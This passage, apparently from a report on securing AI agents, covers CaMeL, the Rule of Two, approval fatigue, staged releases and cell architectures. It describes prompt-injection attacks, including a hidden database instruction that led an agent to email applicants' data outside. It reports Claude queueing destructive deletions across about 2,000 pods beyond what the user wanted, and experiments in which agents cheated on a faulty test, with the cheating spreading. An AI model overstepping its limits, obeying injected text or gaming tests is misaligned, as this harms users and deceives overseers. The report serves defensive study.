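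Parkinson and colleagues propose a more flexible limit, which they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more within bounds set by its owner. Each loan expires and uses up part of a budget that refills over time. Writing uses more of the budget than reading, and loans use more as the agent approaches the "lethal trifecta" of untrusted content, private data and an outside channel. In their example, a loan uses 1.5 times the normal amount when one of the three is present and three times when two are. The agent can't obtain the third, even if its permission for one of the others has expired, because it may still remember what it read.

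The agent sees these prices when it plans, and could choose a way to do the task that uses less of its budget. Parkinson and colleagues have not run experiments, so whether agents would do this is an open question. A hijacked agent might ignore the prices, but a separate credential issuer enforces the budget and the forbidden combination.

A budget would also help with repeated actions. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from keeping to least privilege over time. Progent's conditions apply to the arguments of one call, so the example rule for Acme would allow ten payments of $900, or $9,000 in total, unless the policy changed after the first. As with Binance's signing service, it is safer to limit the total amount of money that can leave.

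Permissions can also combine across agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, notes that an agent with no access to sensitive data may have the authority to approve someone else's access. Suppose one agent can request salary records and another can approve those requests. Separate policies for the two agents could allow both steps, and an attacker who influenced both agents would then get the records.

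Even a rule that specifies the payee is only as reliable as the source of the payee's details. If the user writes "pay the attached invoice", a model has to copy the account number from the invoice into the policy. If the invoice is forged, the resulting rule is precise but permits the wrong payment. Progent would treat the new rule as an expansion of the policy, but the person approving it would see an ordinary-looking account number. To catch the forgery, the system would have to track where the number came from, as CaMeL does.

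## CaMeL and similar designs: keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

The biggest limit on the analogy between command networks and AI agents is that a language model has no separate channel for commands. The user's request, the tool descriptions and a stranger's email all reach it as one stream of text, and any part of that stream can affect what it does next. A network, by contrast, can carry its operator's commands on a separate channel from its customers' data. Viasat's attackers had to break into a management segment before they could command the modems, and sending an ordinary email through a modem would not have been enough.

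Older software had similar problems. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) traces many vulnerabilities to computers that store programs and data in the same memory. Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), says he named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which text that someone types into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text to the database separately. Language models have no reliable way to keep the two separate, so CaMeL and similar designs do it with ordinary software outside the model.

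### The dual-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as VAR1. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, the controller stores it as VAR2, and the privileged model sends a command to display VAR2. If the email contains an order to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. The controller may pass an answer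 back to the privileged model if it comes from a fixed list, such as "complaint" or "refund request", because such an answer can't contain new instructions.

Willison described his own solution as "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. Untrusted text can also still change the values that the privileged model's actions use, a flaw he had not noticed.

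### CaMeL step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built CaMeL to fix it. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request roughly as follows, according to the explanations in Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*:

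1. The privileged model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted version of the Python language.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the notes and labels them as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns an address and a document name, each in a fixed format.
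4. The interpreter stores both values with labels that record where they came from. Anything it computes from them inherits the labels. The document also carries a label that lists who may read it.
5. Before the interpreter sends the email, a policy written in advance examines the recipient, the attachment and their labels. It might allow the email if the address belongs to a known contact who may read the document, and otherwise ask the user.

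In simplified form, the plan looks like this:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes)
name     = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
document = get_file(name)
send_email(to = address, attachment = document)
```

CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning", but its capabilities are the labels on the data, whereas Hardy's are references that grant access. If an attacker can edit the meeting notes, the labels and the fixed plan protect against different changes:

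| What the attacker puts in the notes | Effect without a data policy | What prevents it in CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| An order to forward the user's inbox | None | The plan has no such step |
| The attacker's address in place of Bob's | The attacker gets the document | The check on the recipient |
| The name of a salary file | Bob gets the salary file | The check on who may read the file |
| The name of an outdated draft that Bob may read | Bob gets the wrong draft | Nothing |

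The dual-model pattern alone would stop only the order to forward the inbox. A tool-call policy like Progent's could check the recipient against a list of approved addresses, but it has no record of how the agent obtained the address.

### Gaps in the guarantee

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add an action to the plan. But if the plan contains a choice, such as "send a reminder if the notes mention a deadline", the text can still determine which branch the program takes, and it can also make a summary false. The rest of the protection comes from the data policies, which someone has to write and maintain. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden and the risk that users will tire of approval requests.

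A plan can also be so flexible that committing to it in advance gives little protection. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow the file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could use whichever tool the file named. With the data policies switched off, an attacker who controlled the file could choose the agent's actions, and two attacks succeeded this way.

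Garby and colleagues also found mistakes in CaMeL's labelling. For example, an untrusted value could lose its label when the program inserted it into longer text. The code that retries failed plans runs outside CaMeL's label tracking, so repeated failures could gradually reveal a secret. The researchers built an alternative system with a machine-checked proof that its labels follow the data correctly. Its protection still depends on the developer labelling the sources correctly and putting checks in the right places.

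The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to several agents working together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent fetched job applicants' details from a database, and a second included a summary of them in its request to the third, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it followed an instruction hidden in the database and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. All three agents had worked as designed. The summary was a semantic edge, as described earlier.

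Multi-CaMeL, a version of CaMeL for systems of several agents, gives each message between agents one field for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The receiving agent's privileged model never sees the data field, so the data stay untrusted as they pass between agents. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL.

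### How many tasks CaMeL completes

CaMeL makes agents complete fewer tasks, and the size of the drop depends on the model and on whether the data policies are switched on. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on 15 models with downloadable weights, most of them small. The table combines those results with results from Peters-Gill and colleagues and from Garby and colleagues, all for tasks without an attack.

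| Test | Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL without data policies | CaMeL with data policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent AgentDojo, 97 tasks | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | Not tested |
| Same, without the 52 tasks the model refused | Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | Not tested |
| Multi-agent AgentDojo, 97 tasks | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | Not tested |
| AgentDojo banking, 16 tasks run three times | GPT-5.2 | Not tested | 66.7% | 37.5% |
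| AgentDojo, 97 tasks | Average of 15 open models | 59.4% | Not tested | 24.9% |

The banking result suggests that the data policies can reduce performance as much as the fixed plan does. With only 16 different tasks, the margin of error is more than 20 percentage points either way, but a second model's score also fell to 37.5% when Garby and colleagues switched the policies on. The results for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 therefore probably understate how much full protection reduces performance.

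More capable models seem to lose less performance with CaMeL, though not consistently. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5's score fell from 87.5% to 82.1%, but Fable 5's fell from 88.4% to 67.0%. Small models often can't write a usable plan. Xu and colleagues found that in 68% of its attempts, one model failed to produce a program that would run. CaMeL also used about 94,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per task, compared with 28,000 for an unprotected agent, partly because it repeatedly sent programs back to the models for correction.

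In return, only 20 of 13,935 attacks on those 15 models succeeded, compared with 2,322 without protection. GPT-5.5, however, resisted all 949 attacks on multi-agent AgentDojo without CaMeL. The benchmark uses fixed attacks, but a real attacker can keep adjusting the wording, so strong models may still need CaMeL. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes research in which such attackers defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of those defences had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. They relied on training, prompts or filters to recognise an attack. CaMeL's fixed plan doesn't depend on any model recognising one, so the case for CaMeL rests more on its design than on its benchmark scores.

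Two later systems try to reduce CaMeL's drawbacks. In CapLite, before reading any outside data, the model lists every action that will change something, but it can still choose what to read as it goes. Ordinary code then checks that each recipient, amount or destination appears in the user's request. In tests, none of the 13,935 attacks succeeded. CapLite completed 28.1% of tasks, slightly more than CaMeL, and used about 17,000 tokens per task. In the example with Bob, CapLite would have to ask the user to confirm the address, because it appears only in the notes.

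CaMeLoT checks every path through the plan before any tool runs. For example, a company could require its incident team to approve disconnecting a computer. If a path lacks that approval, CaMeLoT sends it to the privileged model to repair the plan. CaMeL on its own might detect the problem only after hours of analysis. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to limit the number of paths, so it can reject some safe plans.

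### Plan-then-execute and AgentSandbox

CaMeL is a strict form of a more common design called plan-then-execute. A planner writes a list of steps before the agent reads anything from outside, and an executor carries them out. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) says that the design fixes the sequence of actions but doesn't protect the data passed between them. If the plan is to summarise a company report from the web and email it to the chief executive, an attacker who controls the website can put a malicious link in that email.

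They recommend giving the executor only the tools for its current step, so that it can't send email while it is adding up costs. This matters most when the executor is itself an agent that chooses its actions as it reads, because injected text can then influence it within a step. Revising the plan is another weak point. If the planner reads a tool's output to decide what to do next, an attacker can use that output to affect the new plan.

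AgentSandbox, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, limits how much data a hijacked agent holds and how long it runs. A persistent agent keeps the user's profile and never communicates with outsiders. For each task, it creates a temporary agent that receives only the personal data the task needs and runs only until the task ends. A firewall with fixed rules checks the temporary agent's messages to and from outside services, and a filter checks its report before the persistent agent reads it.

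Suppose the user wants a trip to Paris, and a compromised flight-search tool returns an instruction to pay $500 to a stranger. The temporary agent may try to follow the instruction, but the firewall can block the payment, and the instruction won't affect the user's next task. Unlike CaMeL, AgentSandbox lets the model that reads untrusted text choose actions. It also relies partly on models to decide which data to share, and those models can make mistakes.

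### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A company can also restrict which permissions an agent holds at the same time, without changing its design. Willison advises against combining private data, untrusted content and external communication, which he calls the lethal trifecta. Vendors have usually fixed reported attacks by closing the route the data left by. They can't do this for users who connect tools from several suppliers, because each tool may be safe on its own.

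The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An agent that deletes files or makes payments on a stranger's instructions can do harm without revealing anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore adds changes to the list. Within one session, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of three properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
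- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person's approval, or another reliable check.

Take a support agent that reads customers' email, looks up their accounts, sends replies and issues refunds. It has all three properties, so the rule forbids it to work alone. The company has these choices:

| Properties | What the agent may do alone | What needs a person or another system |
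|---|---|---|
| A and B | Read the email, look up the account and draft a reply | Sending the reply, issuing a refund |
| A and C | Read and answer email in an isolated test system | Anything that involves real accounts or the company's real mail |
| B and C | Issue refunds that staff have requested | Reading customers' email |

Willison objected that combining A and C can still be harmful, and that Meta's diagram was wrong to call it safe. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any system that matters to the user's security, and Meta changed "safe" to "lower risk". Under that definition, an agent that answers customers directly probably has B as well, even without access to accounts, because a hijacked agent could use the company's real mail system to send customers a malicious link from the company's address.

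That leaves A and B, with a person approving each reply. If the company gets 1,000 emails a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, staff would spend more than eight hours a day approving replies. Meta also lets an agent with A and B send messages to trusted recipients. The company could use this exception for routine replies if ordinary software gave the agent access only to the account in question and sent the reply only to the address on file. An impostor who wrote in a customer's name would then get no reply, but might still trick the agent into sending the real customer a malicious link.

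Refunds are easier to separate. One agent could read the email and fill in a form with an order number and a request type from a fixed list. Ordinary software would check that the order number contains only digits and belongs to the sender's account. A second agent, which never sees the email, could then issue refunds within set limits. A customer could still request an undeserved refund, but couldn't give the second agent any other instruction.

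Meta allows an agent to change its properties during a session if the change breaks the attack path. For example, an agent could browse the web and then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it accesses internal systems. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that it doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or a person who approves requests without reading them.

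### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Separating instructions from data gets in the way of many useful tasks, because they require an agent to act on what it has just read, as with the linked GitLab issues described earlier. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to a web browser, which runs new code from untrusted sites. The browser tracks which site supplied each piece of code and confines the code accordingly. Agents can't reliably identify the source of the instructions they find or confine them in the same way.

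The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) lists the loss of such tasks as a drawback of some defences, and test results confirm this loss. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures under CaMeL and multi-CaMeL happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw the data. In 43% of CapLite's failures without an attack, the plan left out a change the task required.

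One response is to accept that the agent will handle fewer tasks. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. That restriction is reasonable for an agent that processes payroll, but less so for a general assistant. Better planning can recover some of the lost tasks, because a CaMeL program can contain loops and branches, but only for situations the model expects.

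Garby and colleagues offer another reply, which they call endorsement. The plan can mark a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted, but only before the agent reads it. With endorsement, their agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs on the model Qwen3.7-plus, compared with 30 without it. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both used the same task, in which the user asked the agent to make the payment described in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Endorsement leaves a record of each exception, but a model could carelessly mark too much data as trusted.

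The objection is weaker for tasks that need only a value from the text, such as Bob's address, because the plan can leave a space for the value and a policy can check it. It is much stronger when the text supplies the actions, as a to-do list does. Then the user is giving the list's author some authority over the agent, and the safest design would limit the agent to what that author is allowed to do. To do this, the company would need a reliable way to tell who wrote the list.

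Tracking where data came from also can't show whether they are true. In the earlier forged invoice example, CaMeL could record that the account number came from the invoice, but it would label the number on a genuine invoice the same way. The company can reduce this risk by taking the account number from its own supplier records, which the sender of an invoice can't edit, and using the invoice only for the amount.

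## Second approvals, staged commands and separate cells

Progent, CaMeL and Meta's Rule of Two leave some decisions to a person. This limits an agent only if the person refuses dangerous requests, and people who get many requests often approve dangerous ones.

### When approval becomes routine

The best data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. It warned of "approval fatigue", in which people who get many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the acceptance rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

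Most of those prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so Anthropic tested people's attention more directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

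Anthropic used the study to justify making the classifier the default. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so an engineer who could lose a real database might be more careful. But the low stakes don't easily explain why refusals fell during a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

The results also show that a second check can add little. People refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. This may be because commands that look harmless to the classifier also look harmless to people.

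Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not permitted it to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

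Frequent prompts can even lead users to give an agent more authority. Parkinson and colleagues warn that users who face repeated requests are likely to approve broad permissions to get on with their work. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt.

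Users are more critical of larger decisions. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, compared with 3% of permission prompts. They may have rejected many plans because they disliked the approach rather than because they saw a danger, but the higher rate at least suggests that they read the plans. So a company will probably get more protection from a few important approvals than from hundreds of small ones. Okta's *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends reserving approvals for actions such as deleting live data, transferring money and changing security settings.

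The request also has to show the approver what the action will do. "Delete 2,000 running jobs, with no backup" is easier to judge than a line of code. Software outside the agent should count the jobs, because a hijacked agent could give a false number. As with Multi Admin Approval at Stryker, the approver must be outside the requester's blast radius. Okta suggests sending the request to a separate device while the agent waits without the privilege. Anthropic's classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Text on a malicious web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, though the agent could copy some of it into a tool call.

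### The CrowdStrike update

Staging limits how much damage a bad command can do, even if everyone has approved it. The simplest form is gradual release, in which a company sends a change to a few machines and watches them for a while before sending it to a larger group. An accident in July 2024 shows what this can prevent.

The security firm CrowdStrike protects customers' computers with a program called a sensor, and regularly sends it new rules for detecting attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released an update to these rules that crashed Windows, and withdrew it at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That is an average of about 109,000 for each of the 78 minutes before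 it was withdrawn. Computers that were offline throughout that time were unaffected, but withdrawing the update did not repair those that had already crashed. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the sensors to be back online.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the template for one kind of rule, which had 21 fields, and the sensor, which supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the mismatch did no harm. One of the July rules required a particular value there, so the sensor tried to read a 21st value, past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. The program that checked new rules passed the faulty one because it was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values.

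CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, starting with its own staff and then early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The detection rules skipped these stages and reached computers running any version released since February, so staging the sensor releases gave no protection against a fault in the rules. A company could make the same mistake with AI agents if it introduced a new model gradually but changed a shared prompt or tool description for every agent at once.

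Suppose CrowdStrike had first sent the rules to 1% of the computers for an hour, then to 10% for an hour, and then to the rest. The faulty rule crashed a computer the next time Windows reported a certain common kind of event, so the first hour would probably have exposed it. About 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A fault that took 90 minutes to appear would affect 850,000 computers, and one that took more than two hours would affect all 8.5 million.

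Each stage therefore has to last longer than the fault takes to appear. That is realistic for a crash, but an attacker can wait until the stages are over. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed inactive at first and went unnoticed for months, so it would have passed through ordinary stages. An intruder who controls the release system may also be able to skip the stages, unless another system enforces them.

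CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for its detection rules and given customers more control over when they receive them. The rules are meant to detect new attack techniques quickly, but customers in the last group now wait longest for that protection.

### Limits on quantity and delayed deletion

A company can also limit how many objects one command may affect. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. Claude had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The classifier stopped Claude. A limit of 20 pods per command would have blocked the kill command without any judgment about what Claude was trying to do.

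But an agent could get around that limit by sending 100 commands for 20 pods each, so the company also needs a limit over time. If an agent can destroy at most $m$ objects an hour and the company takes $D$ hours to notice, the loss is at most

$$m \times D$$

With a limit of 20 an hour and a delay of three hours, the agent could destroy 60 pods. At Stryker, where the reported rate was about 440 devices a minute, even a generous hourly limit would have saved most of the devices. The system that carries out the commands should enforce the limit, and the limit should cover all accounts together so that an intruder who controls ten accounts can't do ten times the damage.

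Some large operations are legitimate, such as shutting down a whole cluster the company no longer uses. These can go to a second person for approval. Because the requests are rare, that person is more likely to read them.

A service can also delay deletion by hiding a record immediately but keeping the data for another seven days, so that staff can restore it. Anthropic relies on a similar safeguard when it lets Claude edit files in a project without consulting the classifier, since version-control software makes those edits easy to review. Delayed deletion helps against an intruder only if the account that deletes the record can't also shorten the delay or erase the hidden copy. It doesn't help with stolen data, which nobody can take back.

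Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal for an "Irreversibility Budget", which deducts an amount for each of an agent's actions according to the lasting loss it would cause. Moving 500 files to a recoverable folder might use less of the budget than permanently erasing five. This would direct people's attention to the actions that most need it, provided that software outside the agent decides which actions are reversible.

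### Ten controllers instead of one

Staging leaves a single controller in charge of everything, while cells divide the work among several. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) compares cells to the watertight compartments of a ship. A service built this way works roughly as follows:

1. The company chooses a way to divide its work, such as by customer.
2. It builds several complete copies of the service, called cells. Each has its own servers and database and handles only some of the customers.
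3. A simple program called a router sends each request to the right cell.
4. A control plane creates cells, moves customers between them and installs updates in one cell or group of cells at a time.

AWS designed cells mainly to contain accidents, such as a faulty update or a request that crashes the server handling it. Cells can also contain an intruder, but only if each has its own credentials. If one administrator's login works in all ten cells, an intruder with that login can get into every cell. AWS encourages companies to put each cell in a separate cloud account, which helps keep the credentials separate.

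Suppose a company has 10,000 machines under one controller, and there is a 2% chance each year that an intruder takes over the controller and destroys them all. The expected loss is 2% of 10,000, or 200 machines a year. The company then divides the machines among ten controllers, each with 1,000 machines and its own independent 2% chance of compromise. The expected loss is still 200 machines:

$$10 \times 0.02 \times 1{,}000 = 200$$

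But the chance of losing all the machines falls from 2% to $0.02^{10}$, or about one in 100 quadrillion. The chance of losing at least one cell rises to

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18.3\%$$

In most of those cases the company loses exactly one cell. It loses two or more in the same year only about 1.6% of the time.

Now add a shared fault, such as a flaw in software that all ten controllers use, with a 0.5% chance each year of destroying every cell. If $s$ is the chance of the shared fault, $p$ the chance of losing each controller separately and $n$ the number of cells, the chance of losing everything is

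$$s + (1-s)p^n$$

The second part is practically zero with ten cells, but the first doesn't depend on the number of cells at all.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing something | Chance of losing everything | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | 2% | 2% | 200 machines |
| Ten independent cells | 18.3% | Almost zero | 200 machines |
| Ten cells with a shared fault | 18.7% | 0.5% | 249 machines |
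| 100 cells with a shared fault | 86.8% | 0.5% | 249 machines |

Going from ten cells to 100 makes each ordinary loss smaller but leaves the 0.5% yearly chance of a shared fault unchanged. To reduce that risk, the company has to find and remove the shared fault. This is difficult because such a fault appears on average once in 200 years, so a company could go decades without seeing one and still be exposed.

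Dividing the machines doesn't reduce the expected loss, so it makes sense only if losing all of them at once is more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth of them. That is often true. A manufacturer that loses one machine in ten can probably keep shipping, while Stryker's production and shipping were down for nearly a month.

Dividing the controllers can make secrets less secure. If each of the ten cells holds a copy of the full customer database, an intruder needs to break into only one of them to steal it. The yearly chance of a complete leak would then rise from 2% to 18.3%, so the company has to divide the data as well.

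Dividing the company's systems may also change the 2% figure. AWS argues that cells fail less often and recover faster because engineers can test a small system at its full size. But it also lists disadvantages, including more complexity, higher costs and a need for specialised tools. If staff looked after ten controllers less carefully than one, and each controller's risk rose to 3%, the expected loss would be 300 machines, not counting any fault the controllers share.

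All the cells share the router and the control plane. AWS calls the router a single point of failure and recommends keeping it as simple as possible. The control plane is more dangerous if an intruder controls it, because it can change every cell. Updating the cells one at a time limits the damage from a mistake, but not from an intruder who can order the control plane to update them all at once.

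### What agents share

A company could give ten groups of agents separate credentials and still leave them with several shared faults:

| Shared part | How one fault reaches every cell | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Text that hijacks one agent will often hijack the others | Use a different model for important checks |
| Gateway to models or tools | An intruder can read or change every agent's requests | Run a separate gateway in each cell |
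| Tool registry | Every agent receives the same altered tool | Fix the tool's version and update one cell at a time |
| Token issuer | An intruder can create credentials for any agent | Give each cell its own issuer and signing key |

The model is the hardest of these to separate. An attacker who finds an email that hijacks one agent can send the same email to the other nine. Separate credentials still limit what each hijacked agent can do, but the ten attacks are no longer independent. Using several models should help, although models from different companies can share weaknesses and each additional model needs its own testing.

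### Cheating that spreads through shared work

Agents can also influence one another through the work they share, without an attacker. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code specifically to satisfy a test, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that made the faulty test pass anyway had cheated.

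Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of those that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents had no power over one another and each worked in a private copy of the task, so the cheating spread only through the text they read. This makes the record a semantic edge in the earlier graph.

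In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. They may have learned a working method from the rejected code. A company might do better to remove rejected work from the record than to label it, though Vaid has not tested this.

A mistaken approval was worse, because other agents took it as permission. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had reversed the approval. So an approval that other agents can see can affect much more than the action it covers.

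Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. No work in these networks was labelled as accepted. In networks where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. In networks where they posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share was 12% at the end. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

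Cheating carried over less when a new agent started fresh. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This supports designs such as AgentSandbox, which starts a new agent for each task.

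These results may not apply to other kinds of work. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, so the ranking may depend on the setting. If a company used only the model that resisted this kind of cheating, all its agents would still share that model's other weaknesses.

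### LiteLLM and Smithery

LiteLLM is an AI gateway, a program that connects other software to hundreds of language models. A gateway usually needs a company's keys for several model providers. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, put LiteLLM's downloads at over 95 million a month.

On 24 March 2026, intruders published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists what the added code looked for, including cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets stored in program settings. The blast radius therefore covered much more than the LiteLLM gateway's own keys. Some victims may not have known they used LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and tool servers can install it automatically.

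The intruders got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its software. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms that the compromised scanner exposed a token for publishing releases. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explain that every step of their build ran in one shared environment, which also held long-lived publishing credentials. The scanner could therefore read those credentials, although it didn't need them.

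LiteLLM says the altered versions were available for about 40 minutes. NHS Digital, the technology body of England's health service, reported in an alert that they were available for about three hours, from 10:39 to 13:38 UTC. LiteLLM also warned anyone who had installed the package before 16:00, so a company checking its exposure should use the longest of these periods.

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged gateway were not affected because it used fixed versions of its components and didn't download the new release. Waiting one day before installing any new version would also have avoided this attack. Dholakia and Jaff now plan such a waiting period for their dependencies. They are also dividing their build process into four isolated environments and replacing the long-lived publishing credentials with temporary ones. If the isolation works, a compromised scanner would not have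 access to the publishing credentials.

A flaw at Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers, shows that separate compartments can still share one controller. In June 2025, researchers at the security firm GitGuardian obtained a credential from Smithery's build system. The credential was meant to give access only to stored software, but it also let them run commands on more than 3,000 separate applications that Smithery hosted, most of them MCP servers. They could then read the keys that clients sent to a server. Smithery replaced the credential within a day of the researchers' report, and GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

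### Central registries

A company still needs to know which agents it has, even though these cases might suggest keeping nothing about them in one place. Okta, which sells identity systems, recommends a central registry that lists each agent's owner, purpose, access to data and date of creation. A company whose registry also recorded each agent's software could have quickly found the ones that used LiteLLM, instead of having to ask every team.

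A central system can also revoke access quickly. Suppose staff need 15 minutes to shut off a compromised tool in one cell. If they work through ten cells one at a time, the tool keeps working in the last cell for two and a half hours. Revoking access everywhere at once, as happened with Drift's tokens, avoids that delay.

How dangerous the registry is as a hub depends on what it can do:

| The registry's power | What an intruder in the registry could do |
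|---|---|
| List the agents | Learn which agents are worth attacking |
| Switch agents off | Stop the company's agents from working |
| Grant access or change tools | Gain control of the agents in every cell |

The benefits Okta describes require only the first two powers. A company could keep the list and the off switch in one registry and let each cell grant its own access. An intruder in the registry could cause a serious outage, but couldn't use it to read the data or send orders to the agents. Okta favours enforcing policy for people, programs and agents through a "single control plane". This would be easier to manage and audit, but it could put all three powers in the same hub.

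AWS recommends that cells keep working from the information they already have when the control plane is unavailable. With permissions, this means that a cell that has lost contact with the registry might keep accepting an agent that the registry has revoked. If only the registry can renew credentials, the revoked agent soon stops, but so does every other agent in the cell. Letting the cell renew credentials itself keeps all its agents working, including the revoked one. A company might reasonably let an agent that monitors servers continue during a connection failure, but stop one that makes payments.
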